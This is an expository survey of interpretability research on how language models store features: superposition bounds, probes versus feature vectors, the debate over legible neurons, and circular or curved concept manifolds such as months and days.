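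Within the tetrahedra, languages with similar vocabulary or spelling lay closer together, which an arrangement of random points would not produce. The cause may be fairly superficial. Related languages share many spellings, so the same token can appear in the word lists of two languages and make their vectors more similar. The researchers accept that some of the overlap may come from surface features rather than shared meaning.

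## How many concepts fit in one activation space

Park and colleagues tested 957 WordNet concepts in Gemma-2B, but a model that can discuss law, cooking and chemistry presumably needs many more. Gemma-2B's activation space has only 2,048 dimensions, so the model would have to store many of its features in superposition. How well this works depends on the number of possible features, m, the largest number active at once, k, and the number of dimensions, d. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) worked out how large d must be for given m and k.

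A high-dimensional space has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions. If we choose m vectors at random, each with d coordinates equal to ±1/√d, every vector has length 1. The inner product of two such vectors is a sum of d terms of size 1/d with random signs, which mostly cancel. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the inner product exceeds μ in absolute value is at most 2 exp(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair exceeds μ is below m² exp(−dμ²/2). If m is at most exp(dμ²/4), this probability is below 1, so at least one choice of vectors keeps every pair's inner product within μ in absolute value.

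In 4,096 dimensions, the formula guarantees about 28,000 directions with pairwise cosines below 0.1, or angles of at least 84 degrees. If the cosine limit is raised to 0.2, which allows angles down to 78 degrees, it guarantees about 6 × 10¹⁷. Doubling the number of dimensions squares both figures, so the guaranteed number of directions grows exponentially with dimension.

### Storing a feature and reading it

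A network also has to get the features back out. Garg and colleagues separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that an activation h is a sum of feature vectors,

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m.

Here, a "feature" is the number zᵢ itself, which depends only on the text. Features are linearly accessible if each one has a linear probe bᵢ such that bᵢ·h differs from zᵢ by less than a tolerance ε. Each zᵢ lies between −1 and 1, and the probes must work for every combination of at most k active features.

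If we substitute the sum into the reading, we get

bᵢ·h = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + Σ zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ),

where the sum runs over the other features. The first term should be close to zᵢ, and the rest is interference.

Garg and colleagues show that a dimension d of order k² log m is enough for a fixed tolerance ε. They use the random vectors above as both feature vectors and probes, and keep all inner products between different vectors below ε/k. At most k other features are active and each contributes less than ε/k, so the total interference is less than ε. The bound on d follows from setting μ = ε/k in the earlier formula.

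They also prove that no arrangement can do much better, because about (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions are necessary. The proof uses the m-by-m matrix C whose entry in row i and column j is bᵢ·aⱼ. C has rank at most d because the vectors aⱼ and bᵢ have d coordinates. With perfect probes, C would be the identity matrix, which has rank m. Alon proved in 2003 that matrices close to the identity also have high rank. If an n-by-n matrix has ones on the diagonal and all other entries are smaller than η in absolute value, its rank is at least of order log n / (η² log(1/η)).

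If d is below the claimed bound, every group of m/(4k + 1) features contains two that interfere by more than ε/k. Otherwise, by Alon's theorem with η of about ε/k, the part of C that belongs to the group would have rank greater than d. With a million features and k = 10, every group of about 24,400 features contains such a pair.

One interfering pair does little harm, but there must be many. The features form the vertices of a graph, with an edge joining each interfering pair. Turán's theorem gives the smallest number of edges the graph can have if every group of features of this size contains an interfering pair. With that many edges, at least one probe must respond to 2k or more other features by over ε/k each. At least k of those features shift its reading in the same direction. When exactly those k features are active in a text, the reading is off by more than ε even though the probe's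 own feature is absent, which violates the requirement.

Far fewer dimensions are enough without the restriction to linear probes. In compressed sensing, a field of signal processing, Candès, Romberg, Tao and Donoho showed in 2006 that on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions suffice. Of all the lists of feature values that would produce the given activation, their decoder picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. With suitable feature vectors, this recovers all the values exactly. The table compares the three formulas, using natural logarithms and leaving out constant factors.

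| Possible features m | Active at once k | Enough for a non-linear decoder, k log(m/k) | Necessary for linear probes, (k²/log k) log(m/k) | Enough for linear probes, k² log m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 115 | 500 | 1,382 |
| 1 million | 20 | 216 | 1,445 | 5,526 |
| 1 billion | 10 | 184 | 800 | 2,072 |

Multiplying the number of possible features by a thousand raises the last figure by half, while doubling the number of active features quadruples it. A layer can therefore store a very large number of features, as long as few of them are active in any one text.

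A tolerance of ε = ½ is enough to tell whether a feature is present or absent. The argument with random vectors requires 4k²(log m)/ε² dimensions, which is about 22,000 for m = 1,000,000 features with k = 10 active. This is more than most of the models in the previous sections have, but the guarantee covers even the worst combination of features, in which all the interference has the same sign. In 4,096 dimensions, ten randomly chosen active features cause interference with a standard deviation of √(10/4,096), or about 0.05. Even the largest of a million such errors would usually be about 0.25, which is within the tolerance, so for most combinations the probes would work in far fewer than 22,000 dimensions.

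Garg and colleagues prove that the same lower bound applies when features are only present or absent and a linear reading only has to fall on the right side of a threshold. A unit in the next layer adds a constant to its reading and applies a non-linear function, but an increasing function doesn't help, because it never changes the order of two readings. Garg and colleagues also note that a next layer with a few thousand units takes only a few thousand readings, so it can't extract an exponential number of features in one step.

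### Two directions for one feature

Probes can work perfectly even when the feature vectors are far from perpendicular. Suppose "cat" has the vector (1, 0) and "happy" has (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. The probe (1, −1) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and the probe (0, 1) does the reverse. Each probe has to be perpendicular to the other feature's vector, but the two feature vectors can form any angle other than 0 or 180 degrees.

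Garg and colleagues take this to an extreme. In a slightly simplified version of their construction, we start with nearly perpendicular vectors cᵢ of length 1 and add two new dimensions, with vectors a* and b* of length 1 along them. We then set

aᵢ = cᵢ + 3a* and bᵢ = cᵢ + 3b*.

Since a* and b* are perpendicular to each other and to every cᵢ, the product bᵢ·aⱼ equals cᵢ·cⱼ, and every probe works as well as before. But any two feature vectors now have a cosine of about 0.9, while each feature vector has a cosine of 0.1 with its own probe. Someone who compared the feature vectors would conclude that all the features are closely related, although they barely interfere.

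The effect in this example depends on long vectors, here of length √10. If no feature vector or probe is longer than γ, the cosine between a feature's vector and its probe is at least (1 − ε)/γ². With γ = √10, this bound is just under 0.1, so the example is almost as extreme as the theorem allows. When no length exceeds 1 and the tolerance ε approaches zero, each probe aligns with its feature's vector, and different features become perpendicular. The familiar picture of one direction per feature therefore requires a limit on lengths, and only isometries preserve lengths.

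The distinction between probes and feature vectors also applies to sparse autoencoders, which learn one vector to detect each feature and another to rebuild the activation from it. The two vectors often differ, and researchers have been unsure which is the feature's true direction. According to Garg and colleagues, the first is a probe and the second is a feature vector, so there is no reason to expect them to match.

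### Features that occur together

The bounds require probes to handle every combination of k features, but many combinations hardly ever occur in real text. "Christmas", for example, appears with "December" much more often than with "July". Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that interference between correlated features can help the network.

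Suppose two words always occur together, so that their values f₁ and f₂ are equal, and the network has one dimension for both. If each word gets the vector 1/√2, the activation is (f₁ + f₂)/√2, and reading the first word with the same vector gives ½f₁ + ½f₂, which equals f₁. Half of the correct value comes from the other word, an effect that Prieto and colleagues call constructive interference. With perpendicular vectors, the network would need two dimensions to recover both values.

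More generally, if the covariance matrix of all m features has rank at most d, a linear network with d dimensions can reconstruct every feature exactly by principal component analysis. This works however many features are active at once, so the k² bound does not apply to such data. The linear solution also has smaller weights, because the squared lengths of its feature vectors add up to d. They add up to about m in the usual arrangement, where a non-linear function removes the interference and each feature vector must have length about 1. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, should therefore favour the linear solution.

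Prieto and colleagues first tested this on 12 artificial features whose correlations form a cycle, using networks of the same design as those in the 2022 work on superposition. With fewer than 6 dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle, as a purely linear one did. With 6 to 10 dimensions, it arranged them in pairs of opposite vectors and used the non-linear function to remove the interference. With 12 dimensions, it gave each feature a direction perpendicular to all the others.

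They then turned to real text, taking the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and leaving out words such as "the" and "of". They cut the articles into about 1.8 million overlapping or adjacent chunks of 20 lines or paragraphs and recorded which words each chunk contained.

The network had to compress each record into a few hundred numbers and rebuild it. With 200 dimensions, the word vectors formed clusters of related words, such as verbs, names and sports. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay restored them. With 1,000 dimensions, the vectors for the months lay in a circle in calendar order. The vectors for "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards those for the months they usually appear with, so "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas".

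Applying principal component analysis directly to the data gives the same circle, so the network learned it from the text. This is good evidence that correlations shape the arrangement of features in a network of this kind. The evidence for the clusters is weaker, because it comes from two-dimensional plots made with UMAP, a method that does not preserve distances. The network also only rebuilds lists of words, whereas a language model predicts the next word, and nobody knows its true list of features.

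### Were the neurons legible all along?

Superposition became popular partly because it explained why many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In a transformer, the neurons are the numbers between the two matrices of each feed-forward step. If a network has more features than neurons, each neuron has to take part in several features. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated things polysemantic. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and concluded that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding. Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders to find the features.

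In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the original examples. In one from 2019, a car feature seemed to be spread over several unrelated dog neurons, stored there for a later part of the network to read out. According to Cammarata, no later part reads that combination, and nobody has published a second example of this kind. Cammarata also explains the neuron that responds to cats and cars as a detector for a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

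Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with an improved design but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100% in the new version. When Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, the smaller ones had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. Under the theory of superposition, one would instead expect more mixtures of unrelated things.

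For language models, the main evidence is Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Many apparent mixtures seem to come from a neuron's history during training. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how weak an activation one counts and on what one regards as a single thing. This is a serious limitation because a broad enough description can turn almost any mixture into one job.

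*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* also reports replies from other researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford University dismissed the essay as little more than a hunch that makes no progress on the basic difficulties. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI safety theory, thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of how leading models work inside and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata acknowledged that some readers had taken the claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

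Potts's objection was stronger in October, before Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* on 10 November. The paper reports measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that divides its feed-forward neurons into groups called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in these experts to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron they studied. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Passages on a similar subject would be much harder to tell apart than random text. Tigges and colleagues, who include Cammarata, also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

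The figure of 92.2% also depends on the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons 23 models need on each token to keep the rise in error within the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from sorting tokens into experts. inneratom-ai has not yet run that check on the model Goodfire used. Another objection concerns the texts used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on unusual inputs, which matter more for safety work than typical ones: gibberish, patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and prompts designed to defeat its safety training.

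Some neurons that appear to mix concepts turn out to add only one to the computation. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that responds to texts about a password-cracking program and to texts about the Gospels. In both cases it promotes the word "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These results support Cammarata on single neurons but leave much of Hilton's objection unanswered, because describing each neuron does not explain how thousands of them work together.

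### Neuron axes and the residual stream

The dispute does not contradict the geometry in the previous sections, which treats the coordinate axes of the residual stream as arbitrary. Neurons belong to a different space, where the model applies a non-linear function to each coordinate separately. Suppose the function replaces negative numbers with zero, so that (1, −1) becomes (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0), which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Because the rotation changes the result, the neuron axes are not arbitrary, whether or not anyone can interpret them.

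Polysemantic neurons can occur without superposition. As *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, features can be perpendicular without lying along the neuron axes. If two features have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features, although the space holds no more features than it has dimensions. Superposition can also occur in the residual stream when the neurons are legible. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this combination, arguing that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference and that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do.

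*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that each neuron multiplies one fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. By inneratom-ai's figures, the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, while its residual stream has only several thousand dimensions. Most of the neurons' vectors must therefore overlap, even if every neuron has a single clear meaning. The 286,000 neurons that matter on a typical token also far outnumber the dimensions, so later layers could not recover each neuron's contribution separately unless the contributions were strongly correlated. Later layers presumably use sums over many neurons, and these sums may well be the concept directions that probes find.

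The neurons' vectors can also describe directions in the residual stream without relying on its axes. Rotating the stream rotates these vectors and any steering vector together, so a neuron's vector that is parallel to a steering vector stays parallel. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons' vectors steered models about as well as vectors from trained methods, but the neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

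## Continuous concepts as curves and surfaces

A single direction suits a concept that can be stronger or weaker, but not the months, because December leads back to January. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) found that language models represent the months in order around a circle, and the days of the week around another.

### Features that need two dimensions

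Put January at the top of the circle, April on the right, July at the bottom and October on the left. Height then measures winter against summer, and horizontal position measures spring against autumn, so one might object that the circle is only two ordinary directions side by side. Engels and colleagues answer this with a definition. For them, a feature is a function that assigns a list of numbers to each text in which it is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits the list into two parts, a and b, that meet either of two conditions:

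- The parts are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). The latitude and longitude of places might be an example.
- The data are a mixture of two groups that do not overlap, one of which lies in fewer dimensions. Breeds of dog would be an example if each breed had its own direction.

A feature is irreducible if it meets neither condition under any rotation. The coordinates of a point on the unit circle are dependent, because a height of 1 forces the horizontal position to be 0. If the data fill the circle, they are not a mixture either, because a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. Seven separate points on the circle would be a mixture under the strict definition, because a line through any two of them contains two sevenths of the data. In practice, Engels and colleagues use two graded scores, the smallest statistical dependence between the coordinates over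 all rotations and the largest share of the data that fits in a thin strip.

They found the circles by grouping the directions of sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder with only two directions for a circle would need both at nearly every point, which the penalty on active directions discourages, so it tends to learn many directions spread around the circle, with high cosines between neighbours. The researchers sorted about 25,000 directions from layer 7 of OpenAI's GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters by cosine, rebuilt activations from one cluster at a time, and looked at plots for about 500 of the clusters. Three clusters showed the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, respectively, in order. By the graded scores, these ranked 9th, 28th and 15th of the 1,000.

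Among about 2,000 clusters in Mistral 7B, they found only the days and months again. Either such features are rare or the method misses many of them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to suspect the method. An autoencoder can also represent a curve with a few directions that span its subspace. These directions need not be similar to one another, so grouping by cosine similarity would separate them.

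### Moving a day around the circle

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them sentences to complete, such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but correctly answered only 8 and 10, so having the circles is not enough to do the arithmetic.

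The researchers then fitted a linear map from the five directions of greatest variation to a circle with seven evenly spaced days. For each question, they moved the activation from the original day's position to another day's, and set everything outside the circle to its average over all questions. At layer 8 of Mistral, the log-odds of the old answer against the new one averaged −2.58, or odds of about 13 to 1 for the new answer. With the plane they had found by clustering, the average was −2.01, or about 7 to 1. When they applied both layer-8 maps to layer 6, the fitted map no longer worked (0.029, or roughly even odds), but the clustering plane gave −2.32. The clustering had not used these questions, so this is good evidence that the circle is not an artefact of fitting.

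Models evidently read the starting day from the circle, but they need not add by rotating it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by ordinary addition. It computes 6 + 8 = 14 around layer 18 and later converts 14 to February. When they transplanted the relevant part of an activation from a month question into a plain addition problem, the model output the month question's sum, such as 14, in over 60% of cases (counting answers exactly 100 too high as matches). At the position where the model writes its answer, they could not reliably find a circle before layers 22 to 25.

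### A theory of distance on the curve

None of this explains what the distance between two points on such a curve means. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) proposes a theory of this distance in four steps.

The first step is the multidimensional linear representation hypothesis. The representation of a text x is a sum over the features F(x) present in it:

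Ψ(x) = Σ ρ_f(x) v_f(x).

The number ρ_f(x) is positive and measures how strongly feature f is present. The vector v_f(x) has length 1 and lies in a subspace V_f reserved for that feature. In a text about a rainy Tuesday in March, one term might encode the weather, another the day and a third the month. As the month changes, the vector for the month turns within its subspace. If v_f is the same for every text, this reduces to one direction per feature.

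Next they describe the concept itself, apart from any network, as a metric space (Z, d), which they call the feature. Z is the set of the concept's values, and d is the distance between them. A concept that is only present or absent has a single value. A hierarchy is a set of separate values with distances measured along a tree. The dates of the year form a loop.

The third step, the continuous correspondence hypothesis, is that a continuous map φ assigns each value z a different unit vector φ(z). If Z is compact, the inverse of φ is also continuous. The representation manifold then has the same shape as the concept up to stretching and bending, so a loop remains a loop and an interval remains an unbroken curve with two ends.

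Finally, they assume that for nearby values the cosine between two vectors depends only on the distance between the values, and falls as the distance grows:

cos(φ(z), φ(z′)) = g(d(z, z′)²), with g′(0) < 0,

where g has continuous second derivatives. It follows that every path on the manifold is longer than the corresponding path in the concept by the same factor:

length on the manifold = √(−2g′(0)) × length in the concept.

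The proof starts from the squared distance between two unit vectors, which is 2 minus twice their cosine. For a small step d, the cosine is 1 + g′(0)d² plus a term of order d⁴, so the squared distance is about −2g′(0)d², and the distance is about √(−2g′(0)) d. If we cut a path into n steps, the error in each is at most of order 1/n², so the total error is at most of order 1/n and goes to zero as n grows. Every path's length is therefore multiplied by the same factor, √(−2g′(0)), so the shortest path between two values corresponds to the shortest path between their vectors.

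### Two loops for the same year

Let θ be the time of year, expressed as an angle. The simplest representation is the circle (cos θ, sin θ). Two dates at distance d have cosine similarity cos d = 1 − d²/2 + …, so g′(0) = −½ and the factor is √1 = 1.

The loop (cos θ, sin θ, cos 3θ, sin 3θ)/√2 also consists of unit vectors, but the cosine between two points whose values of θ differ by d is (cos d + cos 3d)/2 = 1 − (5/2)d² + …. This gives g′(0) = −5/2 and a factor of √5, or about 2.24. The loop is therefore 14.05 long, compared with 6.28 for the circle.

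| Months apart | Cosine on the circle | Cosine on the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | −0.87 | −0.43 |
| 6 | −1 | −1 |

The months lie along the loop in calendar order, but January has a higher cosine similarity to May than to March. Path length along the loop ranks them correctly, with March at 2.34 from January and May at 4.68.

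A network might benefit from using the more complicated loop. A linear probe on the circle can only compute a cos θ + b sin θ + c, which rises once and falls once in a year. On the loop it can also compute cos 3θ, which peaks every four months and so could mark the start of each term in a school with three terms. The same applies to a concept with two ends, such as the years of a century. If the years lay on a straight line, a probe's reading would rise or fall steadily along it, so no probe could single out the 1940s. On a curve with separate coordinates for z and z², the reading can peak in the middle. Modell and colleagues use a curve in p + 2 dimensions to make every polynomial up to degree p readable. Each layer starts with linear operations, so such a curve makes more functions of the value available to the next layer. They show an advantage of bending, but they did not test whether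 networks bend curves for this reason.

Extra dimensions also leave less room for other concepts. Engels and colleagues extend the counting argument for nearly perpendicular directions to nearly perpendicular subspaces. The number of subspaces they can guarantee still grows exponentially with the dimension of the activation space, but the exponent is divided by the square of the dimension of each subspace. Moving from a circle in two dimensions to a loop in four therefore cuts the exponent to a quarter. This number is a lower bound, and the true capacity may be much larger.

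### Colours, dates and years

Modell and colleagues examined three concepts. For two of them, colours and dates, they used an OpenAI embedding model that converts each text into a single unit vector in 3,072 dimensions. They gave it dates from "1st January" to "31st December" and sentences about objects of different colours. When reduced to three dimensions, each set of vectors formed a bent loop, and the colours followed the order of the colour wheel.

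They took the GPT-2 activations for years that Engels and colleagues had isolated with an autoencoder, joined each point to its ten nearest neighbours, and measured the distance from 1900 to every other year along these links. The resulting order matched the calendar with a Spearman correlation above 0.99 and a Kendall correlation of 0.97, which means that about 98.5% of all pairs of years were in the right order. Both correlations depend only on order, so stretching the curve would not change them. They therefore support continuous correspondence but not the claim about lengths.

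If the distance between two years is the number of years between them, path lengths on the manifold should be proportional to that number. They were not, because recent years were further apart on the manifold than early ones. Modell and colleagues then measured distance by the difference in log(2019 − year), since OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. This makes the step from 1998 to 1999 nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901, and the correlation with path length was 0.99. For dates, the ordinary distance around the year had a correlation of 0.97 with path length. Modell and colleagues call the result for colours only weakly plausible.

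### What the theory takes for granted

The choice of metric deserves the most caution. The logarithm is reasonable, because a model has presumably read more about recent years, but the researchers adopted it after the simpler distance had failed. Some metric will fit any smooth curve, because we can define the distance between two values as the length of the curve between them. A good fit is therefore evidence only if the metric is simple or the researchers chose it beforehand. Modell later developed a probe, described in the next section, that learns from the activations which functions of a concept are linearly readable.

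The assumption that the cosine depends only on distance is also stricter than the proof requires. It forces a smooth curve to bend equally sharply everywhere, because the term of order d⁴ depends on the curvature, but the proof needs only the first term to be the same everywhere. So a real curve could fail the assumption and still satisfy the conclusion about lengths.

The embedding model's vectors all have length 1, but Modell and colleagues had to rescale the GPT-2 activations to unit length. Engels and colleagues note that the points for days, months and years resemble a cone more than a circle, since the direction of greatest variation measures intensity. Rescaling removes that information. It also makes path lengths depend on the coordinates. Suppose we double the second coordinate of every point on the plain circle and rescale the results to length 1. The points still form a circle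 in the same order, but a path now moves twice as fast near (1, 0) and half as fast near (0, 1). Any invertible linear map therefore preserves the shape of a concept, but it can make the claim about lengths false.

Flat plots can hide part of a curve's shape. The first two coordinates of the four-dimensional loop above trace a perfect circle less than a third as long as the loop. Similarly, Modell and colleagues found that the circles of days and months in Mistral 7B weave through a third dimension. But they had to reduce the OpenAI vectors to a few dimensions before simple distances fitted, and they saw clear structure in the dimensions they left out. Their results for colours and dates therefore describe a selected part of each representation. Nearest-neighbour links can also mislead, because one false link across a bend creates a shortcut that can make many path lengths far too small.

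Compactness rules out cases such as an interval without its right-hand end, which can wrap exactly once around a circle and so make two distant values neighbours. Dates and the years of one century pose no such problem. A set of seven separate days is also compact, but it contains no continuous path from Monday to Tuesday, so the theorem is vacuous for it. The theory can describe lengths in the week only if the model also represents times between the days.

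Engels and colleagues thought Mistral might do so, because "very early" on a day moved its point towards the previous day and "very late" towards the next. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" had effects of similar size. Steering halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the hour the model predicted for a train by about a minute at most, whereas an equal step off the circle changed it by one to two hours. In ordinary web text, the activations formed seven clusters once they removed the shift that each context gives to all seven days.

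By contrast, *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports smooth changes in output along a curve fitted through the days of the week. But Gupta and colleagues found that the changes became step-like when they steered at layer 2 instead of layer 28. The week is best described as seven points in a circular order. Colours and dates have many more values, and Gupta and colleagues leave open whether continuously varying concepts such as colour behave differently.

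### A sphere, and some quantities without curves

The theory also applies to surfaces. On an ordinary sphere of radius 1, the cosine between two points is the cosine of the angle between them, so the factor is 1, as for the circle. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) looked for such a sphere in seven models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. They used 188 objects (bright stars, constellations, galaxies, nebulae and star clusters) in 25 prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is". They then used linear regression to predict each object's position on the celestial sphere from the eight directions of greatest variation, leaving that object out of the fit.

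In six of the models, the best regression explained 65 to 85% of the variance, with median errors of 12 to 21 degrees, compared with 90 degrees for random guesses. A flat star chart would need a seam where the longitude jumps from 360 degrees back to 0, and the researchers found no trace of a coordinate with such a jump. The signal was much weaker with prompts about other properties, such as an object's temperature or discovery. Since the original prompts were requests for an object's neighbours, part of the signal may come from the models preparing similar answers for objects in the same region. Leaving out Betelgeuse still leaves its constellation, Orion, in the data, so an association between the two names could account for some of the accuracy.

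Not every ordered quantity produces a curve. The next section covers a study that found curves in how Claude tracks the length of a line of text. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) later looked for similar curves in three smaller models by averaging the activations for each value of a quantity. For the column of a table and the depth of nested brackets, one direction accounted for over 90% of the variation among the averages. The averages for a number's order of magnitude needed four or five directions and showed no clear order, though linear probes could partly predict the order of magnitude.

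Even for brackets, the single dimension may mostly separate "outside all brackets" from "inside", because in Gemma-2-2B the average activations for depths 2 to 10 pointed in almost the same direction and only depth 0 stood apart. Averages can also hide a wide spread among the individual activations, as Bassi and Tomar acknowledge.

### Whether curved features count as linear

Lee and colleagues are right that the circles refute the linear representation hypothesis if it requires a separate direction for each concept, since December cannot be next to both November and January along a single direction. Bhalla and colleagues also argue that the hypothesis does not cover curved features, because it concerns directions, while distances along a curve carry meaning.

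Modell and colleagues adopt the other reading, in which the circles extend the hypothesis. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) goes further and includes multidimensional manifolds in its statement of the hypothesis. Engels and colleagues first called their paper "Not All Language Model Features Are Linear" and added "One-Dimensionally" after other researchers had discussed it. They accept that a circle is linear in the sense that it lies in a low-dimensional subspace. Linear probes can also recover both of its coordinates.

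The second reading is more useful, provided that it limits the subspaces. Modell and colleagues' version of the hypothesis allows a single feature to have the whole activation space as its subspace. Any activation is a positive number times a vector of length 1, so the formula would then hold for every network, including an untrained one. Engels and colleagues propose a more informative version, which requires many irreducible features, only a few of them active at once, each in a low-dimensional subspace nearly perpendicular to the others. The circles are compatible with this version.

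*How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test of how much of an activation is curved. The test uses tangents, the directions in which one can move without leaving the manifold. A point on a ray from the origin lies along its tangent, while a point on a circle around the origin is perpendicular to its tangent. Projecting an activation onto the tangent directions should therefore keep its straight parts and remove its curved ones.

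One test of this method used a small network that added numbers modulo 53, using circles, and also copied a list of eight numbers. Keeping only the tangent part preserved the copying but reduced the addition to chance, and keeping only the remaining part did the reverse. In three language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, most of the interpretable content was in the tangent part, except in tasks known to involve curves. This content was measured with a linear map from activations to words, which may bias the measurement towards the straight parts. The test would also miss cones, which arise if, for example, a month's vector can change length as well as turn. The direction from the origin to the point is then a tangent direction, so the test counts the whole feature as straight.

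## Finding these curves in a working model and testing whether it uses them

A plot of average activations can reveal a curve, but each activation also encodes other information about the text. Separating the curve from the rest is a statistical estimation problem. Researchers then have to test whether the model uses the curve. A probe cannot settle this, as earlier sections explained. Steering can show that changing the activations changes the output, but not that the model uses the curve when nobody intervenes.

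Even the two together can mislead. For example, a network might represent the year z years after 1985 by the activation (a, b, c) = (z, z, 0) and then output a + c. As a probe, the direction (0, 1, 1) gives b + c = z, which is correct. As a steering vector, it raises c by 1 and so moves the output by one year. Removing each activation's component along it leaves (z, z/2, −z/2), which halves the output. All three tests succeed, yet on real texts the output comes from a alone. The two interventions work only because they make c nonzero, which never happens on real texts. Adding (1, 1, 0), the difference between the activations for consecutive years, avoids this problem, though it doesn't reveal whether the network uses a or b. So it matters how closely an altered activation resembles a natural one.

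In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to decompose a probe that tells true statements from false ones. The directions closest to the probe's direction were not necessarily those that affected the model's behaviour. A probe can also score well by memorising which words go with which label. The usual check, described in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and see how much worse it does.

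### The Manifold Probe

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, assumes that an activation is a sum,

x = φ(z) + η,

where φ(z) is the point on the curve for the concept's value z, such as a year, and η encodes everything else. Modell also assumes that η is statistically independent of z. A curve that occupies d dimensions has the form

φ(z) = f₁(z)u₁ + … + f_d(z)u_d,

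so estimating it means finding the functions f and the directions u. An ordinary linear probe for the year fixes the function in advance, as f(z) = z, and learns only the weights. The Manifold Probe learns the function as well. It minimises the average of

(f(z) − w·x − b)²

over f, w and b, with f scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, because otherwise f = 0 would fit perfectly. It then looks for a second function that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

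This recovers the curve because, for fixed weights w, the best f(z) is the average of w·x over all texts with the value z, up to scale and a constant. Since η is independent of z, it adds only a constant to this average, and the part that varies with z is w·φ(z). Every function the probe finds is therefore a weighted sum of the curve's coordinates. Regressing the activations on each function then gives its direction u.

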